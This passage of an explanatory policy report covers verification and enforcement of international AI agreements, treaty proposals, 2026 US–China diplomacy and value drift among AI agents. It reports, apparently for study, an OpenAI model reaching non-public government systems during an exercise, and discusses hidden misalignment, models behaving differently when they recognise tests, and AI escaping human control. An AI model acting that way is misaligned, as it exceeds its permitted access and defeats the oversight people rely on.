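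Monitors would also have to work quickly. If they had a 30% chance of finding a secret training run each month, they would find it within three months 66% of the time and within six months 88% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has tested such monitoring against a government trying to cheat.

Whistleblowing is among the few monitoring methods ready today, but AI may make it less useful. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 76%. With 20 people, it would be about 10%. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might talk. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, but the developer would control that training.

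### Proofs that don't reveal secrets

Cryptography could let a developer prove some facts about its model without showing the model to inspectors. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The code doesn't reveal the parameters, but it will no longer match if the developer changes them. When the model answers a question, the developer can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer without revealing anything else about the model.

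Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that does this, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as running the model normally, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve* (2026). Monitors could reduce this burden by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the developer had to prove one answer in a thousand, its computation would rise by 7% to 9.5%.

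A proof like this can confirm which model gave an answer, but it can't rule out another model running somewhere else. It would also have to cover training, a much bigger calculation, to verify most limits on development.

Neutral hardware could make more checks possible. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters," small groups of computers that two rivals secure together so that neither has to trust the other with everything. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, so it knows they run the agreed tests correctly. The inspected country guards the room and controls what leaves it, so the inspectors might learn only whether a model passed.

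A simpler device could record the data entering and leaving a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would help monitors check what a known cluster had been doing, but not find a hidden one.

### What the December 2026 announcement changes

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in some of the encryption methods that secure internet traffic. According to Anthropic (2026), the flaws lie in the mathematics itself but don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but plan to move their own systems to the newer standards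 by mid-2027.

Many verification schemes rely on digital signatures to show that a report came from a particular chip. If a scheme used one of the weakened methods, someone who knew the weakness might be able to forge reports or read confidential ones. The companies haven't said which methods are affected, so outsiders can't yet tell which proposals would need to change. No AI agreement depends on these systems yet, and designers can adopt the newer standards from the start. Chips already in use will be harder to fix if their signature method is built into the hardware.

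The discovery also creates a problem of trust that new standards won't fully solve. Two American companies and their government knew about these weaknesses before almost anyone else. Chinese officials considering a scheme that depended on cryptography would have to ask whether the United States had another secret way to break it. American officials would have the same worry about China if Chinese models caught up. A country with a large lead in AI might be the only one able to forge the proofs everyone else relied on.

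Monitors should therefore be able to replace the cryptography quickly, and should check digital reports against physical evidence such as chip counts and power readings.

### How AI helps small countries check large ones

Analysis used to be a major obstacle for small countries. Suppose a government wants to examine recent satellite images of 10,000 industrial sites every month. If each site takes an analyst an hour, the government would need about 60 full-time analysts. If an AI system could do the job for $1 a site, it would cost $10,000 a month. The images would still miss things, but the government could ask informed questions without depending on a great power's intelligence agency.

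Zero-knowledge proofs help in a similar way because the kind FlashProve uses take a lot of computation to produce but little to check. The developer would do most of the computing, and every member of an agreement could check the same proof on its own computers. Sharing proofs is also safer than sharing secrets with dozens of governments, any of which might leak them.

However, many monitors are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Five countries that each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a violation will together spot it 97% of the time, compared with 90% for a central agency that catches nine in ten. But if all five use the same AI model, and there is a 30% chance that the model can't recognize this type of violation, their combined rate falls to 68%.

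The best models also come from companies in the United States and China, the countries that most need watching. A small country could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't switch it off. Open-weight models are usually some months behind the best ones. They are probably good enough to read images and documents, but may not be good enough to find a flaw in a rival's cryptography.

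### How AI strengthens a single enforcer

AI makes monitoring data easier to analyze, but countries still have to collect it. Large powers have spy satellites, informants and access to communications that small ones can't match. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would want to catch the other. This seems reasonable while the two remain rivals. If they agreed to overlook each other's violations, other countries might be unable to prove it.

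Some monitoring technology could also be used for control. Designers could make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission from a monitor. This would make enforcement almost automatic, but whoever issued the permissions could shut down other countries' AI systems. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

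There is already evidence that AI helps governments control their populations. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared records of unrest across China with police purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest. In places that had bought more, weather that would normally bring people out to protest later had less effect. The companies that won these contracts also developed more software afterward, including commercial products, so political control and technical progress reinforced each other.

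This evidence is about one government watching its own citizens, which is much easier than one state controlling the others. Several autocracies could use the same technology and remain rivals. But the technology makes a central ruler more worrying, because it could help that ruler suppress resistance that might otherwise remove them. AI could also make monitoring lopsided, since a government that watches its citizens closely may deter whistleblowers while its rivals' employees remain fairly free to talk.

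### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies have recently let outsiders monitor them from the inside. One is Anthropic, which announced in October 2026 that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

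In November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment and was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report, discloses the removal, as METR's agreement with the company allowed, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. That may satisfy a customer, but a rival government would probably want to see the evidence.

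Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The objection about social ties may be overstated, since METR's report led to calls for new regulation. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

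OpenAI announced a more limited program in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

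*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' complaints that the assessors' access was too narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this type of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

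Even so, assessors working inside a developer can notice things that tests of a finished model would miss. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

METR works at both companies, which shows that expertise can concentrate monitoring in one organization even without government involvement. METR can learn from one company what to look for at the other, but it could also miss the same problem at both.

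### The choices that decide who enforces

AI makes evidence easier to analyze, but it doesn't give countries equal access to that evidence. Without deliberate effort, the United States and China will most likely monitor each other while other countries rely on one or both of them. If one of the two gained a large lead in AI, it might become the only effective monitor.

The most important choice is who receives the evidence. If a central agency collects sensor readings and publishes only its conclusions, members can't check its work. If several members receive the same readings directly and analyze them with different tools, they can challenge the agency and one another. Some readings will be too sensitive to share widely, but members could still send their own experts to run tests inside a trusted cluster. Smaller countries could share the cost of a monitoring center with its own computers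 and models.

Governments should also separate the power to observe from the power to shut chips down. Baker and colleagues note that a licensing system could let monitors see every permission without being able to refuse one. Violations would take longer to stop, but the monitor could not threaten to shut down everyone else's AI systems.

Finally, an agreement needs a rule for when a country expels the monitors. Nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. An AI agreement could do the same and confiscate the country's deposit. The penalty would have to take effect without a vote that the country or its allies could block. Otherwise, monitoring would continue only as long as the country allowed it.

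## Proposed AI agreements and the diplomacy of 2026

Few proposals for AI agreements specify what should happen if a member expels inspectors. One draft treaty allows responses up to military force. In 2026, the governments that would have to sign such a treaty agreed only to hold talks.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and two colleagues on the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop progress toward AI that far outperforms people until someone knows how to build it safely. Under their proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join.

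The draft's main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 calculations and requires supervision of runs above 10^22. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the ban would start at a twentieth of that. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored data center. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A cheat who could link a hundred such clusters efficiently would reach 10^24 in 18 days.

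Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so the draft also bans research that would produce them. This ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher with a good idea may need only a few chips to test it.

A shared technical body would look for violations, with help from national intelligence agencies. Members would respond first with trade restrictions and sanctions, then with sabotage, and finally with force. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to chips and could face the same measures. A member that wanted to leave would first have to convince the others that it couldn't build the banned systems.

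The draft concedes that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist. Its escalating responses to violations also have a gap, because a threat to bomb a data center is believable against a small country but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. In practice, fear of restarting the race would have to restrain the United States and China, while force restrained everyone else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

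*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could restrain one another without a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks if possible and physical attacks if necessary. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

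This is distributed enforcement at its simplest, and it deals directly with breakout, because the rivals act before anybody has won. But they have to act on a guess. Suppose a state would lose L if its rival became dominant, sabotage works with probability s, and an attack costs C, including the risk of retaliation. If p is the chance that the project will otherwise bring dominance, attacking is worthwhile when

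p × s × L > C

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 10, the state should attack once p exceeds 20%. Four out of five projects that only just meet this test would never have brought dominance.

Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that rivals may not detect a bid for AI dominance, since a breakthrough in algorithms need not change the size of anyone's data centers. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the analogy with nuclear deterrence, because a state can bury or scatter an AI project but can't hide its cities from retaliation, and the threat of sabotage is worthless if the sabotage fails.

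Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that a rival needs only a fair chance of noticing, not certainty, and that large projects leak. They suggested drawing the line at AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement, which gives states something more definite to look for than "dominance". But this line doesn't help much if all the leading companies are approaching it together, as they seem to be, because each government would then have to attack others for something its own companies were doing.

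### A joint project or a licensing club

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that countries build the most advanced AI together in one international facility and ban such work everywhere else. Members would no longer race one another. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority, but only after controls were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own work first, and it refused. A joint AI project would face the same argument about who gives up what first. Whoever controlled the facility could also become a central ruler.

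In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested a less demanding arrangement, a licensing club in which an international body would certify each country's regulation of AI and each country would license its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified ones or sell them chips.

| Design | What it limits | Who detects | Who punishes | What happens to outsiders |
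|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training runs, chip clusters, some research | Shared technical body, national intelligence | Members, up to military force | No chips, and the same threat of force |
| Sabotage | Any bid for dominance | Each state's spies | Whichever rival feels threatened | There is no membership, so all are possible targets |
| Joint project | Advanced work outside the facility | Members | Members | No share in the results |
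| Licensing club | Whatever the common standards cover | Auditors of national regulators | Members, through trade | Lost markets and chips |

The licensing club looks the most achievable, because trade penalties are easier to impose than air strikes. It is also the least able to restrain the United States and China, for the same reasons that tipping is unlikely to work on them.

### What AI companies and their staff asked for

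On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei set out a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

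If a new generation now takes six months, the wait would stretch that to eight or nine, slowing progress by 25% to 33%. A foreign rival that was six months behind and kept to the old pace would catch up after two or three generations. The wait therefore makes most sense if American companies adopt it while their government seeks the same from China.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company proposes rules that smaller competitors would find harder to meet. However, the plan would also let the government stop that company's own training runs, which its head would be unlikely to want if the aim were simply to stay ahead.

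### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the United States calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the word "artificial." They also set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

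Both governments described these as ways to exchange views and information. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running by early October. But in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still said the two countries were establishing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither government has said publicly who staffs it, what counts as an incident, or what the other side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure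 for an attack.

In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. It isn't clear whether the United States would have had to tell China about this, and a channel between those two countries would not warn Australia.

Some on the Chinese side wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published after the September summit, says the negotiators had run short of time and planned to take up specifics in November. It calls for a common scale of risks, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for a government that fails to report. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent wanted to exchange methods of testing models before release.

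There is no public sign that the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. The governments still hadn't announced a date on November 17. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen two days later, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions no session of the dialogue. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as due that month. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met quietly.

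Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said afterwards that some minimum safeguards would be good but that the two hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). He told the other Pacific leaders that he opposed strong regulation.

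The most specific result came from Bessent, who said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes only the general statement about human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

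"Involved" can also mean very little. In September, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Although humans were involved at every stage, an officer caught the mistake only just before the operation began.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China and on renting computing power to Chinese users abroad. Even these restrictions may be becoming less effective. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy under license, as it tried to build its own.

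### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

The proposal would include countries that the US–China talks leave out, and disclosure to twenty governments would be more useful than a private channel between two. But Stan notes that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so other countries would be agreeing to standards that Britain had not yet imposed on its own developers.

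The measures of 2026 differ most in whether anyone could enforce them.

| Measure | Status | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Request to the US government | Nobody |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal for a US law | The US government, if Congress passed it |
| US–China dialogue | Talk | Nobody |
| Incident channel | Voluntary commitment to share warnings | Nobody |
| Human involvement in military action | Understanding described by one side | Nobody |
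| Manchester Compact | Proposed principles | Nobody, as described so far |
| US chip restrictions | Limit in force | The United States alone |

The only enforceable limit between the two powers is one the United States imposed on China. An agreement would require both countries to accept limits.

Talks can still be useful without setting limits. The Moscow–Washington hotline, which began operating in August 1963, two months after the agreement to build it, limited no weapons, but it gave two governments that had nearly gone to war a quicker way to explain themselves. An AI channel could do the same, and officials who handle small incidents together may find it easier to negotiate limits later. Abiri points out that the weakness of such a channel is that a warning comes only after something has gone wrong. He proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they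 release a powerful system.

### How quickly a limit goes out of date

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, it estimated that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on its mostly software tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year.

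The table assumes that governments had opened talks that month and that progress continued at the same rate until they signed. It uses the length of formal negotiations for four earlier treaties and leaves out the time needed for ratification.

| Treaty | Length of negotiations | Growth in time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 9 months | 6 times | About 4 working weeks |
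| New START (2010) | 11 months | 8 times | Nearly 6 working weeks |
| SALT I, on missiles (1972) | 30 months | 320 times | More than 4 working years |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 6 years | 1 million times | Too long to mean anything |

The last row shows that nobody should extend the trend that far. But even negotiators as quick as those in Montreal would be signing limits written for systems much weaker than those that existed by the time they signed. The United States and China took 28 months after their first formal AI talks to agree on an incident channel.

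Limits on computing power go out of date more slowly. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, if MIRI's proposed ban on algorithm research failed completely, a permitted training run of 10^24 operations would in four years match one that takes 8 × 10^25 today, four times the estimate for GPT-4.

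Members could let a technical body revise the limits, much as the ozone treaty lets a majority of its members tighten its limits. But even if the body met every six months, AI systems' time horizons would triple between meetings at the current rate, so it would have to set limits for systems it expected but had not yet tested.

Governments could also pause the largest AI training runs while they negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in 1958 while they discussed a ban. The pause held for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. A treaty followed in 1963, but it allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. A pause on training runs would keep a proposed limit from becoming outdated during the talks, since the systems it covered would largely stop improving. But it would also give the side that was ahead a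 reason to prolong the talks and the other side a reason to cheat.

### The case against any agreement

Opponents of an AI treaty can argue that compliance would be unequal, because employees and journalists can expose a secret project more easily in the United States than in China. If a hidden project had a 70% chance of exposure each year in the United States and a 20% chance in China, its chance of staying hidden for three years would be about 3% in the United States and 51% in China. The same treaty would then constrain the United States much more than China. Inspections are supposed to correct this, but the country that most needs inspecting also has the most reason to obstruct them.

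The second objection is that delaying advanced AI would mean losing benefits that could be enormous. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million preventable deaths. A twenty-year halt, which some supporters of a treaty might consider short, would lead to 120 million.

An agreement would also favor whoever was ahead when the parties wrote it. A company with billions in revenue can afford licenses and resident evaluators, but a start-up may not be able to. Countries without advanced AI would be in a position like that of the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons while five other members kept theirs. The officials who ran the system would have power over an extremely valuable technology and little reason to declare that the danger had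 passed.

Finally, the agreement might fail anyway. Chips and knowledge would accumulate while it lasted, so its collapse could set off a faster race than the one it stopped. Using force to uphold it might cause the war its supporters hoped to avoid.

This is a strong case against a long, general halt, but the argument from lost lives is weaker than it looks because it depends on how dangerous uncontrolled development is. Six million deaths are about 0.07% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. For a twenty-year delay, the threshold is about 1.5 points. Many AI researchers put the total risk well above that. But a treaty that only postponed the risk, without reducing it, would lose those lives for no benefit.

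The objection about unequal compliance is harder to answer because it applies even to narrow limits. A deal covering only automated AI research would sacrifice far fewer benefits than MIRI's halt and would not affect most companies. But the two governments would still have to let outsiders see how their leading developers work, and nothing they announced in Washington or Shenzhen provides for inspectors.

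## Whether treaties can restrain slow changes in values

Inspectors look for acts that break a rule, such as a hidden data center or a training run above the limit. Even if every member of an AI treaty complied for fifty years, companies and governments might still hand more and more decisions to AI agents that care about growth and little else. The dominant actors would then end up wanting things that the treaty's founders would have hated.

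This gradual change in what the dominant actors want is called value drift, and it is one of the routes to an evolutionary future. Members of a treaty can punish another member for breaking a rule, but drift may have no offender, so threats of retaliation, trade bans and confiscated deposits don't deter it.

### Selection among agents that obey every rule

Values can shift across a population even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose 1% of AI agents put everything they earn into making more copies of themselves. The other 99% spend a little on things they enjoy, so they multiply slightly more slowly. If the gap is 1% per period, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by 1% each period.

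| Periods | Fast copiers' share of all agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 241 | 10% |
| 462 | 50% |
| 683 | 90% |
| 924 | 99% |

The fast copiers need more than four centuries to reach half if a period is a year, but about 15 months if software goes through a period in a day. Either way, they are still below 3% after 100 periods, when stopping them would be easiest but seem least urgent.

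In this example, the slower type can lose share even while it grows and nobody steals from it. If it grows 2% per period, it has over 9,000 times its original numbers by the time it falls to half of the total. Bostrom therefore says a group can lose a competition either by dying out or by surviving with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers the second a disaster too, because the fast copiers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He also concedes that fast copiers could be useful if they added enough to the total.

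A treaty that capped the total number of agents would leave the slower copiers worse off. With the population fixed at one million, the fast copiers would still reach half of it after 462 periods, but the slower ones would fall from 990,000 to 500,000.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital copies of human minds save money by outsourcing their mental work. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that makes their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables, gradually lose out to those who outsource. The result could be a rich and busy economy with nobody conscious in it. Humor and play might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom suspects that advanced minds would find it cheaper to hire an auditor to vouch for their abilities.

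Robin Hanson reached a related conclusion about space in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. As Assadi summarizes the argument, settlers who use resources for anything besides spreading further may lose out to settlers who don't. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy of emulated human brains, most of them copies of a few unusually productive people. He is fairly cheerful about their lives, though Assadi notes that other writers are not.

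All of this is speculative, and a constant 1% advantage over hundreds of periods is a strong assumption. Assadi points out that rapid technological change interrupts selection, because a trait that is advantageous at one level of technology may not be at the next. So the fast progress that makes ordinary AI limits outdated could protect against this kind of drift for as long as the progress continues.

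### Cruisers after 1922 and warheads after 1972

Rivals also look for what a treaty leaves unrestricted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships. It limited smaller, faster cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship, but didn't limit how many a navy could build. Most cruisers of the First World War had been half that size or less. The naval powers now began building them up to the maximum, and a conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. When a treaty signed in London in 1930 restricted cruisers with 8-inch guns, navies turned to large cruisers with 6-inch guns. Japan gave its Mogami class guns just small enough to avoid that restriction and later replaced them with 8-inch ones.

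SALT I, the American–Soviet missile agreement of 1972, froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States kept replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. Its 550 Minuteman IIIs therefore held 1,650 warheads without any extra launchers. By common estimates, the American total of long-range warheads grew by more than half between 1972 and the end of the decade, while the Soviet total roughly doubled.

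The United States had begun deploying multiple warheads before it signed the agreement, so the agreement didn't cause this buildup. The savings on battleships show that the limits were useful. Negotiators can also close a gap once they see it, and later treaties counted warheads. But they could see the gaps because new cruisers and missile tests are hard to hide. If a cap on AI copies led developers to favor agents with narrower interests, which work longer for the same electricity, other treaty members might notice only that output had gone up.

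### What a treaty could limit

A treaty against drift would have to limit something that monitors can measure. The four obvious candidates differ a lot in this respect.

| Limit on | What monitors could measure | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rates | Running copies, estimated from chips and power use | Copies that run faster or do more |
| Resource shares | Each owner's chips, energy and income | A change in values among all owners at once |
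| Changes to AI goals | Whether a model's parameters have changed | Whether the goals changed with them |
| Named traits | Behavior in tests | Different behavior outside tests |

A limit on copying works only if it slows fast copiers to the pace of ordinary agents. If ordinary agents increase in number by 2% per period and fast copiers by about 3%, a cap of 2.5% only doubles the time fast copiers take to become half the population, to about 940 periods. A cap of 2% would remove their advantage, but it would also hold back useful agents that had good reasons to multiply.

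Resource shares are easy to measure by owner. A rule that no developer may control more than 20% of the world's AI chips needs little beyond a reliable chip registry. It would stop one developer from taking over, but the values of five developers with 20% each could all drift in the same direction because they face the same competition. Limiting the share held by agents with certain values would address this drift more directly, but someone would first have to find out which agents have those values.

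Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep the capacities we value. A tax preserves more of the benefits of outsourcing than a ban would, because agents can still outsource the tasks where it helps most. The tax also applies to an activity, which monitors can observe more easily than a motive. But each country would gain business by taxing less than its neighbors, so a treaty would have to set a minimum rate.

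Monitors could check for changes to an AI's goals using the cryptographic commitments described earlier, which reveal any alteration to a model's parameters. But harmless repairs also alter the parameters, and nobody can yet determine a model's goals from them. A model with unchanged parameters may also act differently once it has new instructions or a long memory of past work.

A treaty could instead ban specific traits, such as an AI system's trying to escape human control. Bostrom supports laws of this kind but doubts that they would be enough. Traits that no designer intended can arise through learning or from combinations of abilities, and some people alive today would copy themselves without limit if they could. Preventing every dangerous variant might require a society that bans all experiment, which he calls a "fossilized world."

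### How well anyone can check an AI's values

The best recent evidence on whether inspectors could enforce a rule about traits comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models. One danger it considers is hidden, severe misalignment, in which a model has harmful goals that nobody has noticed and that affect its behavior everywhere. The report rates this as "very unlikely." It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the company actually used, and tests of the finished models. Each argument alone supports no more than "unlikely." Together they can justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company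 believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

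The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. Researchers with deeper access might reach a firmer verdict in either direction. Still, Anthropic wanted to demonstrate its models' good behavior to a friendly reviewer, and a government with something to hide would be much harder to check.

Reassurance based on models' limited abilities also stops holding as models improve. METR (2025) warned, in a review of Anthropic's earlier models, that harmful reasoning could in theory escape the company's tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted a "very low" risk rating for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it had been in use for weeks without a major incident. By August, Anthropic itself had raised its rating from "very low" to "low," according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk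 Report* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who also works on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Good scores may only show that training taught a model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence before anybody tries to write common standards, which a treaty on AI values would need first.

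Drift is also hard to detect because inspectors would have to notice small changes between versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a bad behavior had risen from 1% of test runs to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 2,300 runs of each version. For a rise from 1% to 1.1%, they would need about 163,000. Running that many tests on an AI may be affordable, since there are no test subjects to pay.

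Inspectors would also have to compare each new version with an archived copy of the first, because small changes compound. If each version misbehaves 5% more often than the last, every step looks trivial, but the twentieth update misbehaves about 2.7 times as often as the original. Human institutions can't be checked this way because their founders can't be retested. But more runs and better comparisons can't help if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

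### Whether AI could hold values steady

Archived copies might make slow changes in values much easier to prevent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do nearly all human work, would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly. Institutions built on such systems could then pursue those values for millions of years or longer.

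Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI needn't age, and its owners can store many identical copies and correct errors by restoring whatever version most copies share. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, and the owners repair any damage annually, the chance that a majority are corrupted in a given year is about 1 in 100,000. Assadi adds that if an AI's goals did drift, someone could reset it to an earlier state.

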